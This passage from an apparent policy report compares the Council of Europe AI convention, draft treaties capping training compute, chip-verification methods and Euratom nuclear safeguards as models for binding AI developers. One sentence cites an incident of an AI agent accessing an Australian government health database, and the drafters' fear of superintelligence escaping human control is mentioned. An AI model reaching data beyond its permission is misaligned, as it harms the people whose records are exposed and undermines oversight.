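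The negotiators hoped that states would become stricter. According to the explanatory report, the approach of states that choose other measures is expected to develop as their regulation of the private sector evolves, but the report sets no deadline.

By late October 2026, only three signatories had made declarations, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*:

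- **The EU** will apply Chapters II to VI to companies that place AI systems on the EU market, make them available or use them there. It will do so through the AI Act, and other EU law may also contribute.
- **Norway** will apply the same chapters to private actors. Its declaration is one sentence long and names no law.
- **Ukraine** will take "other appropriate measures". It does not specify them.

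The difference between Norway and Ukraine may turn out to be small, because the principles Norway has promised to apply leave it wide discretion, and Ukraine could still pass a strict law as its "other measure".

### Risk management without a threshold

The convention's main duties on risk are in Chapter V. Article 16 requires each party to adopt or maintain measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate the risks that AI systems pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The measures must apply throughout a system's life and include monitoring and documentation. They must also require testing before first use and after significant changes, but only "where appropriate".

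Each state can therefore decide which systems need testing. The convention doesn't list any tests or require outside evaluators, and it doesn't forbid releasing a system that fails. It has no compute threshold, no duty to report training compute and no separate rules for frontier models. A state could fully comply without learning that the hypothetical developer had trained a model with 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

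The convention also excludes matters of national defence, and a party need not apply it to activities that protect its national security interests. If a company sells a model to both hospitals and intelligence agencies, the convention still covers the model's civilian uses.

The exemption for research matters more to developers. The convention does not apply to research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Ordinary work on an unreleased model is therefore exempt, probably including most training runs. The exception could still cover an incident like an OpenAI agent's access to an Australian government health database, because access to personal health records would affect people's privacy. Once a company releases a model, its design and development are also expected to comply, according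 to the explanatory report, but by then it is too late for an early warning.

Parties must set up independent bodies to oversee compliance and give them the necessary powers, expertise and resources. Each party must also report to the Conference of the Parties, a meeting of representatives of all the parties, within two years of joining and periodically after that. The Conference can discuss problems, make recommendations and help settle disputes amicably, but it has no inspectors and cannot impose penalties. Under the convention, it receives each government's account of its own measures, while the OPCW receives production figures for individual plants and can check them on site.

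### How the EU carries it out

The EU already had the AI Act when it signed the convention in September 2024, so it planned no new legislation. Under the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025), the EU is to implement the convention "exclusively" through the AI Act and, where relevant, other EU law. The European Parliament approved the proposal on 11 March 2026 by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions (European Parliament, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The Council of the EU took the final decision on 21 April, and the EU ratified the convention on 15 May (Council of Europe, 2026).

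Ratification did not change the hypothetical developer's duties in the EU. The AI Act, which is far more specific than the convention, requires the developer's compute notice and safety tests. The EU could repeal the Act's compute threshold without breaching the convention, because the convention doesn't require one.

Ratification may make it slightly harder for the EU to weaken other parts of the Act. Once the convention is in force, the EU will need some law that meets the convention's general duties on risk management, oversight and remedies. But those duties allow delay, as the EU showed when it postponed most of the Act's high-risk rules two months after ratifying.

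The Commission proposed that only the EU, and not its 27 member states, become a party to the convention. It argued that the convention overlaps so much with the AI Act that only the EU has the power to conclude it. Under EU law, an agreement that the EU concludes also binds its member states.

### Signatures, ratifications and entry into force

In late October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database listed 21 signatories to the convention (20 states and the EU), one ratification and no date of entry into force. The latest signature was Albania's, on 15 June 2026. The list might be missing a very recent ratification, since the database's change log shows that it added the EU's ratification on 3 June, 19 days late. Some websites wrongly report that the convention has been in force since November 2025, but nobody had ratified it by then.

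The convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from member states of the Council of Europe. Three months must then pass, and the convention enters into force on the first day of the following month. For example, if the fifth ratification came on 15 December 2026, the convention would enter into force on 1 April 2027.

The EU's decision to join alone makes this condition harder to meet. The EU is not a member of the Council of Europe, so its ratification counts towards the five required but not towards the three that must come from members. All 27 EU countries are members, but under the Commission's plan they will not ratify. The three must therefore come from the other 19 members, 15 of which have signed, including Britain, Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine.

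The Commission wants the EU to have 27 votes in the Conference of the Parties. If it cannot get them, it will propose that the member states accede alongside the EU. But the Conference will settle its voting rules only after the convention enters into force, so this fallback is unlikely to supply the missing ratifications.

The hypothetical developer's five jurisdictions are in different positions:

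| Jurisdiction | Status in late October 2026 | Declaration on companies |
|---|---|---|
| EU | Ratified | Will apply Chapters II to VI through the AI Act |
| United States | Signed | None yet |
| Britain | Signed | None yet |
| Japan | Signed | None yet |
| Gulf state | Not signed | None |

No Gulf state took part in the negotiations, so one could join only after the convention enters into force, and only if the parties agree unanimously to invite it. The United States signed under President Biden, but GPPi's *Anchoring Global AI Governance* (December 2025) calls ratification under President Trump highly unlikely. Even if a later president ratified the convention, the country could choose "other appropriate measures" and leave the developer with only voluntary commitments.

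### Whether weaker duties on companies were worth it

Before the convention was adopted, the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly, made up of members of national parliaments, regretted that the draft did not cover public and private actors "to an equal extent" (CAIDP's *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty*). It called on member states to apply the convention fully to companies (Digital Watch's *Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe calls for comprehensive application*). The weaker coverage of companies is a serious problem for frontier AI because private companies build most of the leading models.

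Defenders of the compromise argue that a stricter text would have had fewer supporters. Javadi writes in *What the Council of Europe's new treaty tells us* that the United States and its non-European allies pressed for the second option, and that the Americans might otherwise have left the talks. GPPi calls the compromises on companies and national security "politically necessary to secure broad participation", but also counts them as gaps.

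The flexibility probably won signatures. The United States, Japan, Canada and Israel all signed, and they might not have accepted a text modelled on the AI Act. But more than two years after the convention opened for signature, the October list showed no ratifications by states. Only the EU had ratified it, and the EU already had a stricter law, so the convention has not yet added a duty for any company.

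The Chemical Weapons Convention has much stricter duties and 193 parties, so strict rules do not necessarily stop states from joining. The comparison with AI is limited, though, because governments had condemned chemical weapons for decades, the main American chemical industry association supported the treaty, and the convention restricts trade in some chemicals with countries that stay outside. AI is also more commercially valuable than most of the chemicals the convention lists, and governments do not agree on which uses of AI to ban.

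Javadi prefers a strong UN treaty that starts with few members and is open to others later. That would suit compute reporting if the first members included the countries where developers are based or keep their chips.

The Council of Europe's convention could also gain stricter rules later. Every party would have to accept an amendment, so a single government could block a compute threshold. But the preamble allows for further instruments on specific issues. A protocol on frontier models could set a compute threshold and a testing standard for the states that ratify it.

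## What the draft AI treaties would require of states and developers

Researchers have drafted treaties that include compute thresholds, which the Council of Europe's convention lacks. These drafts have no official status, and no government is known to have proposed one for negotiation. They nevertheless specify what states would promise, what companies would have to do and who could enter a data centre.

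The drafters all fear that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost every mental task, could escape human control and cause human extinction. Two of the three main texts therefore ban the largest training runs outright.

### The compute cap of 2023

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) contains a complete draft treaty of 14 articles. Each state "undertakes to prohibit" the development, deployment, transfer, possession and use of AI systems above a "Moratorium Threshold" of 10²⁴ FLOP. Each state also "undertakes to regulate" systems between a "Danger Threshold" of 10²¹ FLOP and the Moratorium Threshold, so that companies have to show they follow appropriate safeguards.

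Both duties fall on the state, so each legislature would have to create the offence, choose a regulator and set the penalties. It would also have to decide whether to require testing, because the draft treaty mentions outside audits and predictions of dangerous capabilities only as examples of safeguards.

The hypothetical developer's run of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP is 300 times the cap. Its 100,000 chips perform about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second in practice, so they would reach the cap of 10²⁴ FLOP in about seven hours. Finishing the run before the ban took effect would not help, because the ban also covers possession and use. Once a state had implemented the treaty, the developer could not sell the model or keep a copy there.

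A training run above the cap might still be allowed because of a flaw in the definitions. Miotti defines FLOP as 32-bit operations, but developers do most of their training in 16-bit or 8-bit arithmetic, so the cap, read literally, would not count most of the run.

The draft would require states to report the amount and location of large concentrations of AI hardware to "relevant international authorities", which it does not name. It contains no duty to report a training run. One sentence concerns developers, who "will be required to share evidence" of dangerous AI development through a channel that each state sets up, though even this duty would need a national law.

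If a state breaks the treaty, the others can negotiate with it. They must also report suspected dangerous development to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China can each veto any action. Miotti wants an international agency to verify compliance and adjust the thresholds, but the treaty only commits states to negotiate its creation in good faith. The treaty would enter into force 60 days after the second ratification, probably well before the agency existed. In the meantime, the parties would review the thresholds in Geneva every year, but the draft has no rule on how many votes a change would need.

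### Audits with a power to pause

The Conditional AI Safety Treaty would let a large training run continue if the model passes its audits. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) presents the treaty's provisions as recommendations, so negotiators would still have to write the binding clauses.

National AI safety institutes such as Britain's would set the compute threshold and decide how to count compute towards it. Scholefield and colleagues don't propose a figure, but the highest reporting threshold they cite from existing laws and proposals is 10²⁶ FLOP, so the hypothetical run would almost certainly exceed whatever threshold the institutes set.

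Institute staff would test the model at intervals during training, with access to its inner workings as well as its answers. They could also demand a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risks stay below a set level. American nuclear regulators, for example, aim to keep damage to a reactor's core below one event per 10,000 years of operation. Accredited private firms would audit the developer's security and management. If an institute found the risk unacceptable, states "should ensure" that development pauses.

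National law would have to give the institutes these powers. In Britain, where testing is voluntary, Parliament would need to let the institute demand access and order a pause. The American institute would be best placed to examine the hypothetical developer's model, while the Gulf state could cut power to the chips. Britain and Japan might have to accept American test results, because governments may allow such deep access only to their own institutes.

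An institute would also have to defend decisions based on uncertain evidence. Scholefield and colleagues quote the British institute's own view that tests cannot certify a system as safe. A worrying result does not prove danger either, since a model that answers biology questions well may still be unable to help a novice make a weapon. A developer that lost months of training to a pause would probably challenge the pause in court on that ground.

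Cloud companies would report each customer's compute use to a designated authority. For developers that own their chips, the treaty would rely on sales records, electricity monitoring and inspections.

### A ban with inspectors in the data centre

The most detailed draft treaty comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would require each state "to ban and prohibit" training above 10²⁴ FLOP and not to permit it within its jurisdiction. Scher and colleagues call their figures guesses that need further study.

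Each state "shall report" any training run above 10²² FLOP to a new Coalition Technical Body before it starts. The report includes the training code, the data and an estimate of the compute. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must then both approve the run in writing, and the run may use only methods on an approved list. A Japanese company training a small model in Osaka could therefore need approval from both American and Chinese inspectors. The Technical Body can make exceptions for fields such as medicine and self-driving cars.

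The hypothetical run would pass the reporting threshold after about four minutes and the ban threshold after seven hours. If the developer had finished training before the agreement took effect, it could keep selling the model, which the 2023 draft would not allow. But it could add only 10²³ FLOP of further training, one three-thousandth of the original amount. The MIRI definition of FLOP also closes the gap in the earlier text by counting either the operations in the format used or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher.

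The state has the duty to report and to admit inspectors, so national law must require companies to hand over their code and let inspectors in. Scher and colleagues cite American precedents for a permanent government presence on private premises, including the two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear plant.

The agreement also restricts research that would make AI training much more efficient. Each state must empower an agency to penalise such research, changing its laws if necessary. The agreement does not explicitly require penalties for oversized training runs, although a state could hardly prevent them otherwise. The research restrictions could raise constitutional problems in the United States. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine from printing how a hydrogen bomb works, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule on whether such secrecy violates free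 speech.

This text does not require developers to test their models. The Technical Body may test models trained within the limits, mainly to check whether the thresholds are still low enough, and can halt a training run that shows worrying results.

The Technical Body's head can change a threshold at once if delay would create a security risk. The change lapses after 30 days unless it is approved by the Executive Council, whose only initial members are the United States and China. The new figure would immediately bind a company elsewhere only if its national law referred to whatever threshold was in force, because a statute that specified "10²⁴ FLOP" would first need amending.

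After a breach, the Executive Council can impose closer monitoring, require a state to give up AI hardware, or call for sanctions. As a last resort, states may sabotage, seize or bomb AI facilities, including in countries outside the agreement. The drafters base this on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter. That article refers to an armed attack, and under Article 103 the Charter prevails over other treaties, so the treaty's clause could not legalise an otherwise unlawful strike.

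| | Compute cap (2023) | Conditional treaty (2025) | MIRI agreement (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key verbs | "undertakes to prohibit", "undertakes to regulate" | "should ensure" a pause | "agrees to ban and prohibit", "shall report" |
| Ban | Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Only if an institute finds unacceptable risk | Above 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Oversight | From 10²¹ FLOP | From a figure the institutes set | From 10²² FLOP |
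| Compute information | States report hardware to international authorities | Cloud companies report customers' use to a designated authority | States report planned runs to the Technical Body |
| Who tests | Left to national law | Safety institutes | Technical Body, if it chooses |
| National law must add | Offence, regulator, penalties, testing rules | Powers to demand access and records and to stop training | Training ban, penalties, access for inspectors |
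| After a breach | Negotiation, report to the Security Council | States enforce, including by pausing development | Closer monitoring, loss of hardware, sanctions, force |
| Run of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP | Banned | Allowed if it passes | Banned |

### Thresholds a thousandfold apart

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements or ways of verifying them. Only four specify thresholds. The MIRI agreement would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP, and a proposal by Al Ramiah and colleagues would ban it above 10²⁵. Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* and *A Narrow Path* (Miotti and others, 2025) both set the limit at 10²⁷, which is a thousand times the limit Miotti had proposed two years earlier.

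The hypothetical run is illegal under the two lower limits. Under the two higher ones it needs a licence, which both proposals require from 10²⁵ FLOP, and the same chips could train for about 290 days before reaching the limit. Both proposals also limit processing speed, to 10¹⁹ FLOP per second in *A Narrow Path* and 10²⁰ in Aguirre's text. The developer's chips have a combined theoretical speed of 10²⁰ FLOP per second. If the speed limits apply to training, the data centre would be ten times too fast for *A Narrow Path*, even though the run stays under its limit on total training compute.

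The figures differ so much partly because nobody knows how much compute makes a model dangerous. Scher and colleagues admit this and choose a cautious limit, slightly below the compute used for some leading models of August 2025. They estimate that 50 to 100 existing models had already exceeded it.

Some proposals would restrict who may train a model as well as how large it can be. Several that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed would reserve training above a certain threshold for a joint international laboratory, so private developers could not apply for a licence to train above it.

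### How inspectors could check a report

A register of AI chips shows inspectors which data centres could have carried out a large run. Under the MIRI agreement, each state has 120 days to list every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. The list gives each cluster's location, number of chips, serial numbers where available and network connections. States must update it every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving chips.

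A register does not show what the chips are doing, so the agreement also provides for continuous on-site checks using inspectors, cameras and measurements of power and network traffic. Training needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does. Slower cables could therefore make it very hard to train a large model while still letting a company serve customers.

Inspectors can also repeat part of a declared run. They take a saved copy of the unfinished model, run the next stretch of training with the declared code and data, and compare the result with the developer's next saved copy. A mismatch suggests the developer declared something false. Repeating 1 per cent of the hypothetical run would occupy all 100,000 chips for about 21 hours, so inspectors would have to choose small samples.

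All these checks require inspectors to know where the chips are. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to an owner, but located facilities holding only 15 per cent of them. Epoch looked only for large sites, so intelligence agencies could find more. Satellite images reliably reveal data centres with about 10,000 H100s by their cooling equipment, but smaller ones look increasingly like ordinary commercial buildings.

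An H100 is about as fast as the hypothetical developer's chips. At the same 40 per cent efficiency, hidden clusters would reach the proposed limits in these times:

| H100s | How easy to find | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Difficult to hide | 7 hours | 290 days |
| 10,000 | Usually visible from space | 3 days | 8 years |
| 1,000 | Resembles other commercial buildings | 29 days | 79 years |
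| 100 | Fits in a 12-metre container | 290 days | 790 years |

Enforcing a ban at 10²⁷ FLOP mainly requires inspectors to find very large data centres, while a ban at 10²⁴ FLOP requires them to find clusters that satellites may miss, so Scher and colleagues also rely on sales records, police investigations and whistleblowers. The figures in the table apply only when nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out that a determined state could conceal 10,000 to 100,000 H100s.

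Chips that report their own use could reduce the need for inspectors, but Scher and colleagues expect versions secure enough to resist a government to take two to five years to develop. Koopmanschap and Barten think inspectors could already control known facilities, because they could shut the facilities down if other checks failed. Their study covers only technical feasibility, not whether companies and governments would accept the inspections or how the United States and China would each confirm that the other was enforcing the rules at home.

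### Withdrawal

Both treaties with drafted articles let a state leave if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its "supreme interests". The notice period is six months in the 2023 draft and 12 months in the MIRI agreement, compared with 90 days in the Chemical Weapons Convention. The conditional treaty does not address withdrawal.

A state's withdrawal from a treaty does not automatically free its developers. Duties set by a national statute last until the legislature repeals it, unless the statute says otherwise. If a court has applied a treaty clause directly, the duty ends when the withdrawal takes effect. American presidents have left treaties without a vote in Congress but cannot repeal a statute alone, so the hypothetical developer might still have to report at home after the United States left. But foreign inspectors would lose their treaty right to enter, and a president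 hostile to the rules could enforce them weakly.

Notice periods also give companies time to prepare. A developer could spend the six months buying chips and collecting data, then start a banned training run the day after its government left the treaty.

The MIRI agreement is meant to prevent this. During the notice period, the departing state must disable its large chip clusters or move them abroad to sites the Executive Council approves. If the Gulf state withdrew, the hypothetical developer would lose the use of its 100,000 chips there, even if the United States stayed in. Scher and colleagues found no withdrawal clause this strict in existing treaties. They also note that North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and built weapons despite sanctions. A state willing to endure similar sanctions could keep its chips, unless others were prepared to use force.

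### Objections and the drafters' replies

Critics argue that training compute is a poor measure of danger. The link between compute and capability is an observed pattern, not a scientific law, and it shifts over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability level falls to a third each year. At that rate, a model that took 10²⁴ FLOP to train in 2025 would take about 3.7 × 10²² in 2028.

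The MIRI researchers would prefer to limit capabilities directly, but say nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before training it. Scholefield and colleagues likewise call compute thresholds "necessary if imperfect" and use them only to select models for closer examination. An imperfect threshold works well in a treaty based on audits, because testers can correct some of its mistakes. It works less well in a ban, which stops harmless models above the threshold along with dangerous ones.

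Lowering the threshold as methods improve would make the threshold harder to enforce. If the limit fell to 3.7 × 10²² FLOP, 100 H100s in a container could exceed it in about 11 days. This is the main reason Scher and colleagues want to restrict research as well as training. Without restrictions on research, their cap would gradually lose its effect, so a government that accepted the cap but left research unrestricted would get much less from the agreement than the text suggests.

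Another objection is the loss of competitiveness. The MIRI researchers concede that under their agreement the United States would give up its lead in AI, and that industry and financial markets would bear costs. They reply that the lead is short. In 2025 they estimated that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. They therefore want nearly every country to join, and would normally deny AI chips to those that stay out. This might protect the hypothetical developer from foreign rivals, but the developer still could not train its next model. Under the conditional treaty it would face audits and delays, which would be a much smaller loss if its models passed.

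Companies also fear that their secrets will leak. The MIRI agreement would let staff of the Technical Body examine all training code and data, although it requires access logs and forbids inspectors to remove storage devices. But the Technical Body must pass everything it receives to the United States and China, and may not "filter or withhold information". A European developer could reasonably worry that its secrets would reach competitors. The conditional treaty would give the most sensitive tests to public institutes, whose staff have security clearance. This would limit foreign access to a company's secrets, but other governments would have to trust test results they could not fully check.

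## Companies that report directly to an international authority

Under the MIRI agreement, governments would report their companies' training runs to an international body. Nuclear operators in the EU, by contrast, must account for their uranium and plutonium directly to the European Commission, whether or not their national parliament has passed a reporting law.

The duty comes from the Euratom Treaty, which six states signed in 1957. The treaty created the European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom), which is legally separate from the EU but has the same 27 members and shares its Commission and Court of Justice. Chapter VII covers safeguards, which are checks on whether operators use civil nuclear material as they declared or divert it, for example to a secret weapons programme.

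### From a fuel plant to the Commission

Article 78 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community* (2016) requires "[a]nyone setting up or operating an installation" that produces or uses nuclear material to declare the installation's basic technical characteristics to the Commission. Under Article 79, the Commission must also require operating records, with the details set out in a regulation that the Commission writes and the Council approves.

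The current rules are in the European Commission's *Commission Regulation (Euratom) 2025/974 on the application of Euratom safeguards* (2025), which replaced Regulation 302/2005 on 6 July 2025. Operators will keep using most of the old report forms until October 2028.

A company planning a fuel plant must send a preliminary declaration as soon as it has settled the main design options. The full declaration is due at least 200 days before the first nuclear material arrives. The France-based reactor developer Newcleo has submitted a design under the new rules, according to Abravito's *Newcleo submits its SMR design to Euratom for safeguards assessment*.

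The Commission then consults the operator and the government, and writes rules for that one plant in a decision addressed to the operator. The decision specifies where the operator measures its material, how it keeps its records and which changes it must announce in advance.

If a plant starts the year with 500 kilograms of uranium, receives 300 and ships 250, its accounts should show 550. If the yearly stocktake finds 549.5, the missing half kilogram is "material unaccounted for", and the operator must report it. Operators send a report within 15 days of the end of each month, even if nothing has moved. They must also notify the Commission of larger exports at least eight working days before packing them.

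The Commission oversees around 700 installations and more than 1,500 holders of small amounts, and checks about 9,000 accounting declarations a year. In the 1960s it covered about 140 installations and 29 mines.

### Inspectors and sanctions

Article 81 gives the Commission's inspectors access "at all times" to the places, data and people they need. The Commission consults a state before an inspector's first assignment there, but not before later ones. The state may send officials with the inspector, but they must not delay the inspection.

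If an operator refuses entry, the Commission asks the President of the Court of Justice for an order, and the President must decide within three days. In an emergency, the Commission can issue the order itself and seek approval afterwards. The Commission has no police, so national authorities must then make sure the inspectors get in.

Article 83 lets the Commission punish the company itself. It lists four sanctions, in order of severity:

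- a warning;
- withdrawal of special benefits, such as financial or technical assistance;
- up to four months under an outside administrator or board, whom the Commission and the state choose together;
- withdrawal of some or all of the company's nuclear material.

The list does not include fines. If a company breaches the treaty in a way that Article 83 does not cover, Article 145 requires the Commission to ask the member state to punish the company.

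The Commission used the third sanction in 1990 against Advanced Nuclear Fuels, which made reactor fuel in Lingen, Germany. According to the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 1 August 1990* (1990), workers left a pallet with three boxes of enriched uranium, about 147 kilograms in all, next to a store of empty containers. Another employee assumed the boxes were empty, relabelled them and sent them to the parent company in the United States. Nobody in Lingen noticed until a routine radiation check there.

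The general rule required advance notice only for exports above one "effective kilogram", a unit that multiplies the weight of enriched uranium by the square of its enrichment. The three boxes were well below that:

49.84 × 0.027² + 97.15 × 0.0395² ≈ 0.19 effective kilograms

The company had still breached its duty to give notice, because a 1985 decision addressed to the Lingen plant required notice of smaller exports as well. It had also failed to record the change in its stock.

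The Commission accepted that the export was an accident but ordered four months of administration, limited to safeguards. The administrators could see every document and give instructions to managers and staff. Germany agreed to the appointments in a letter of 15 August (European Commission 1990).

The company appealed in October. Under Article 83 an appeal suspends a sanction, but the Court of Justice can order immediate enforcement. The Court did so on 7 December in its *Order of the Court* (1990), two weeks before the administration was due to end. The company had not objected to the administration continuing.

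In a more recent case, the European Commission warned a Portuguese nuclear research centre that had declared its installation late and had no reliable system for reporting its full inventory. *Commission Decision (Euratom) 2021/1802* (2021) gave the centre three months to report on what it had done to fix the problems.

### How the IAEA gets its figures

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) applied safeguards in 190 states in 2024 and confirmed for 75 of them that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use, according to DevelopmentAid's *IAEA confirms safeguards in place for 190 States in 2024*. Its agreements are with states, not companies. In South Korea, for example, a fuel plant's duty to report comes from Korean law, and the plant reports to a national authority, which sends the figures to the IAEA.

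If a company hides nuclear material, the IAEA cannot punish the company. The IAEA's board can find the state in breach and report it to the UN Security Council, as it did with Iran in 2006.

Since 1977, an agreement has linked the IAEA with Euratom and the Euratom members that have no nuclear weapons, now 26 states. Each nuclear operator sends its accounts of nuclear material to the European Commission, which may pass the data on to the IAEA, and both bodies can inspect the plant. France, which has nuclear weapons, has a separate agreement. The Commission's rules cover France's civil nuclear material but not the material France has assigned to defence.

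According to the French reference work Techniques de l'Ingénieur, both Commission and IAEA inspections are legally inspections of France, even on a company's site. This is accurate for the IAEA, since France is its treaty partner, but less accurate for the Commission, because the operator itself must open its records and can face a sanction if it doesn't. The same work notes that the Commission carries out far more inspections in France than the IAEA does.

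Britain had to replace this system when it left Euratom. The UK government's *Nuclear Safeguards Bill Factsheet* (2018) explains that the Commission had until then done the nuclear accounting that the IAEA expects of a state. Parliament passed the Nuclear Safeguards Act 2018, and the Office for Nuclear Regulation took over the work. It now sends the accounts to the IAEA and arranges the agency's inspections. In its report for 2024, the office said it was still helping the IAEA understand why records at the Capenhurst site differed from the submitted accounts.

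### Contracts with the International Seabed Authority

The International Seabed Authority binds companies by contract. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea gives it control over minerals in the deep seabed beyond national jurisdiction. A company that wants to explore for them needs a contract with the Authority and a sponsoring state that is party to the convention.

The company must accept the Authority's rules and decisions as enforceable when it applies for a contract. It then files a report within 90 days of the end of each year, and the Authority can inspect its installations at sea. If the company commits serious, persistent and wilful violations despite warnings, the Authority can suspend or end the contract. It can also impose monetary penalties. The company can challenge these measures before a special chamber of the law-of-the-sea tribunal in Hamburg. The chamber's decisions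 are enforceable in the territory of every state party, in the same way as decisions of that state's highest court.

National law still matters because the sponsoring state has to make the company comply. In a 2011 advisory opinion, the chamber held that a sponsor is not liable for damage the company causes if the sponsor has adopted and enforced suitable laws. A contract with the company is not enough. The chamber also refused to give developing countries a lower general standard, partly because companies might then look for the most lenient sponsor.

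An AI authority could offer developers similar contracts, with each developer's home state as sponsor. But seabed mining companies sign because the International Seabed Authority controls access to the minerals they want, whereas a developer can train a model without any international body's permission. Participating states would therefore need to make the contract a condition of buying chips or selling in their markets.

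Even the authority's control over the minerals hasn't stopped every company from seeking permission elsewhere. The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, holds an exploration contract through a company sponsored by Nauru. In April 2025 its American subsidiary applied for a mining permit from the United States, which is not a party to the convention.

### A direct-reporting system for compute

Suppose that several states, including the Gulf state where the hypothetical developer trains its model, create an AI authority with powers like Euratom's. The figures in the right-hand column are invented:

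| Step | Nuclear operator | Developer and data centre |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | Full declaration 200 days before the first nuclear material arrives | Number of chips, power supply and network, 200 days before the first chips arrive |
| Planned activity | Notice of larger exports eight working days before packing | Parameters, training tokens and expected FLOP, 60 days before a run |
| Records | Monthly report on stock, within 15 days | Monthly report on chip-hours, within 15 days |
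| Stocktake | Every calendar year | Every year, and after each declared run |
| Inspection | Access at all times, with a court order if the operator refuses | The same |
| Heaviest sanction | Withdrawal of nuclear material | Shutdown of the chips |

Under the Euratom regulation, if someone outside the Community controls an installation, its local management must carry out the duties. If a similar rule covered AI, the manager of the Gulf data centre would have to register the building, file the reports and obtain the model's figures from the American developer.

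The authority could also adapt a Euratom rule for transport companies, which may accept nuclear material only with a signed receipt stating its quantity and type. Under a similar rule, a data centre could start a large job only after receiving a reference number from the authority. A developer could then train there without declaring the run only if the data centre's staff helped.

Suppose the run starts on 1 March, on 100,000 of the building's 110,000 chips. In April the whole building can supply 79.2 million chip-hours. The declared run takes 72 million, and repairs and idle time account for another 2.2 million. That leaves 5 million chip-hours unexplained, enough for 7.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP at the usual efficiency. A second month like this would bring the unexplained total to 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, above the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

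Inspectors would then ask who used the other chips. They could enter the building and interview its engineers, which the Commission cannot do under Articles 91 to 93 of the AI Act.

The treaty should add fines to Euratom's list of sanctions, because a warning would hardly trouble a developer with a turnover of €20 billion. Placing the developer under administration for four months would be more effective, since that is longer than the 87-day training run. But the treaty should not let an appeal automatically suspend a shutdown. At Lingen, two months passed between the appeal and the Court's order. An AI developer could complete about 70 per cent of its run in that time.

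The Commission's decisions for individual plants are a more useful precedent for safety testing than Euratom's accounting rules or chemical inspections, which offer no model for it. After consulting a developer, the AI authority could issue it a decision that lists the tests for one model, names an outside evaluator and sets a deadline. The developer would then know exactly what to do, but the authority would need staff able to choose the right tests.

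### What doesn't carry over from uranium

Inspectors can tell whether uranium has left a plant by weighing what remains and comparing it with the records, but a similar check would miss a copied model because the original stays in place. They also can't recount chip-hours that have already been used, so they would depend on logs and technical checks.

Small errors also matter more in compute reporting. At Lingen, the yearly stocktake differed from the records by about 0.1 per cent of the stock, which the Commission called minimal. In the Gulf data centre, 0.1 per cent of April's capacity is about 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP, enough to train what the EU would class as a small general-purpose model.

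Withdrawing chips or models would also be harder than withdrawing nuclear material. Under Article 86 of the Euratom Treaty, enriched uranium and plutonium belong to the Community, and operators have only a right to use them. AI developers and cloud companies own their chips, so an authority that took them away would probably face claims for compensation. It would also have to find every copy of a model trained in breach of the rules, including any on servers in countries outside the treaty.

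Trade secrets would also cause more conflict. A rival can learn little about how a company makes its fuel from the monthly weight of its uranium, but the numbers of parameters and training tokens could help a rival AI developer. The Euratom regulation offers a partial solution, which is to let inspectors see a plant's original operating records but require the Commission to give reasons when it asks for copies. The AI authority could likewise collect chip-hour totals every month and examine the more sensitive figures only on site.

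Exempting military computing from the treaty would leave another gap. Euratom safeguards don't cover material in military use, and the regulation has special rules for French sites that handle both civil and military material. A data centre can switch from a civil job to a military one in minutes, so a government could keep inspectors out by labelling a run as military.

Euratom's rules have also changed slowly. A 2022 evaluation found that technological progress had gradually made the 2005 regulation less effective (European Commission, 2025). The replacement came in July 2025, and most of its new report forms apply only from October 2028. An AI authority would need a faster way to change its thresholds and forms.

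The states would also have to agree to all of these powers in advance. The six founders of Euratom did so in 1957, when their civil nuclear industries were small and few companies had much to declare. AI developers are already large and have governments that want to protect them. Even Euratom's members kept a say in who administers a sanctioned company. They also promised in the treaty to enforce the Commission's sanctions. Without a similar promise from the Gulf state, the AI authority could order the chips shut down, but nobody there would have to carry it out.

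## Binding rules made or changed without a new ratification

A compute threshold in a treaty is hard to change because states usually have to adopt an amendment, which then binds only those that ratify it. In October 2016, members of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for air transport, agreed to enlarge its governing Council from 36 seats to 40. The change needed 128 ratifications, and the Council still had only 36 seats when members elected a new one in autumn 2025.

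A compute threshold could be badly out of date after nine years. An estimate cited by the MIRI researchers suggests that the compute needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train when states sign a treaty would take about 1.2 × 10²⁴ four years later, and a developer could then train an equally capable model without having to report it. Lists of required tests also go out of date.

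Governments have faced the same problem with ships, aircraft, diseases and weapons. In each field, they consented in advance to a procedure for making or changing rules, so they would not have to ratify every new one.

### Tacit acceptance for ships

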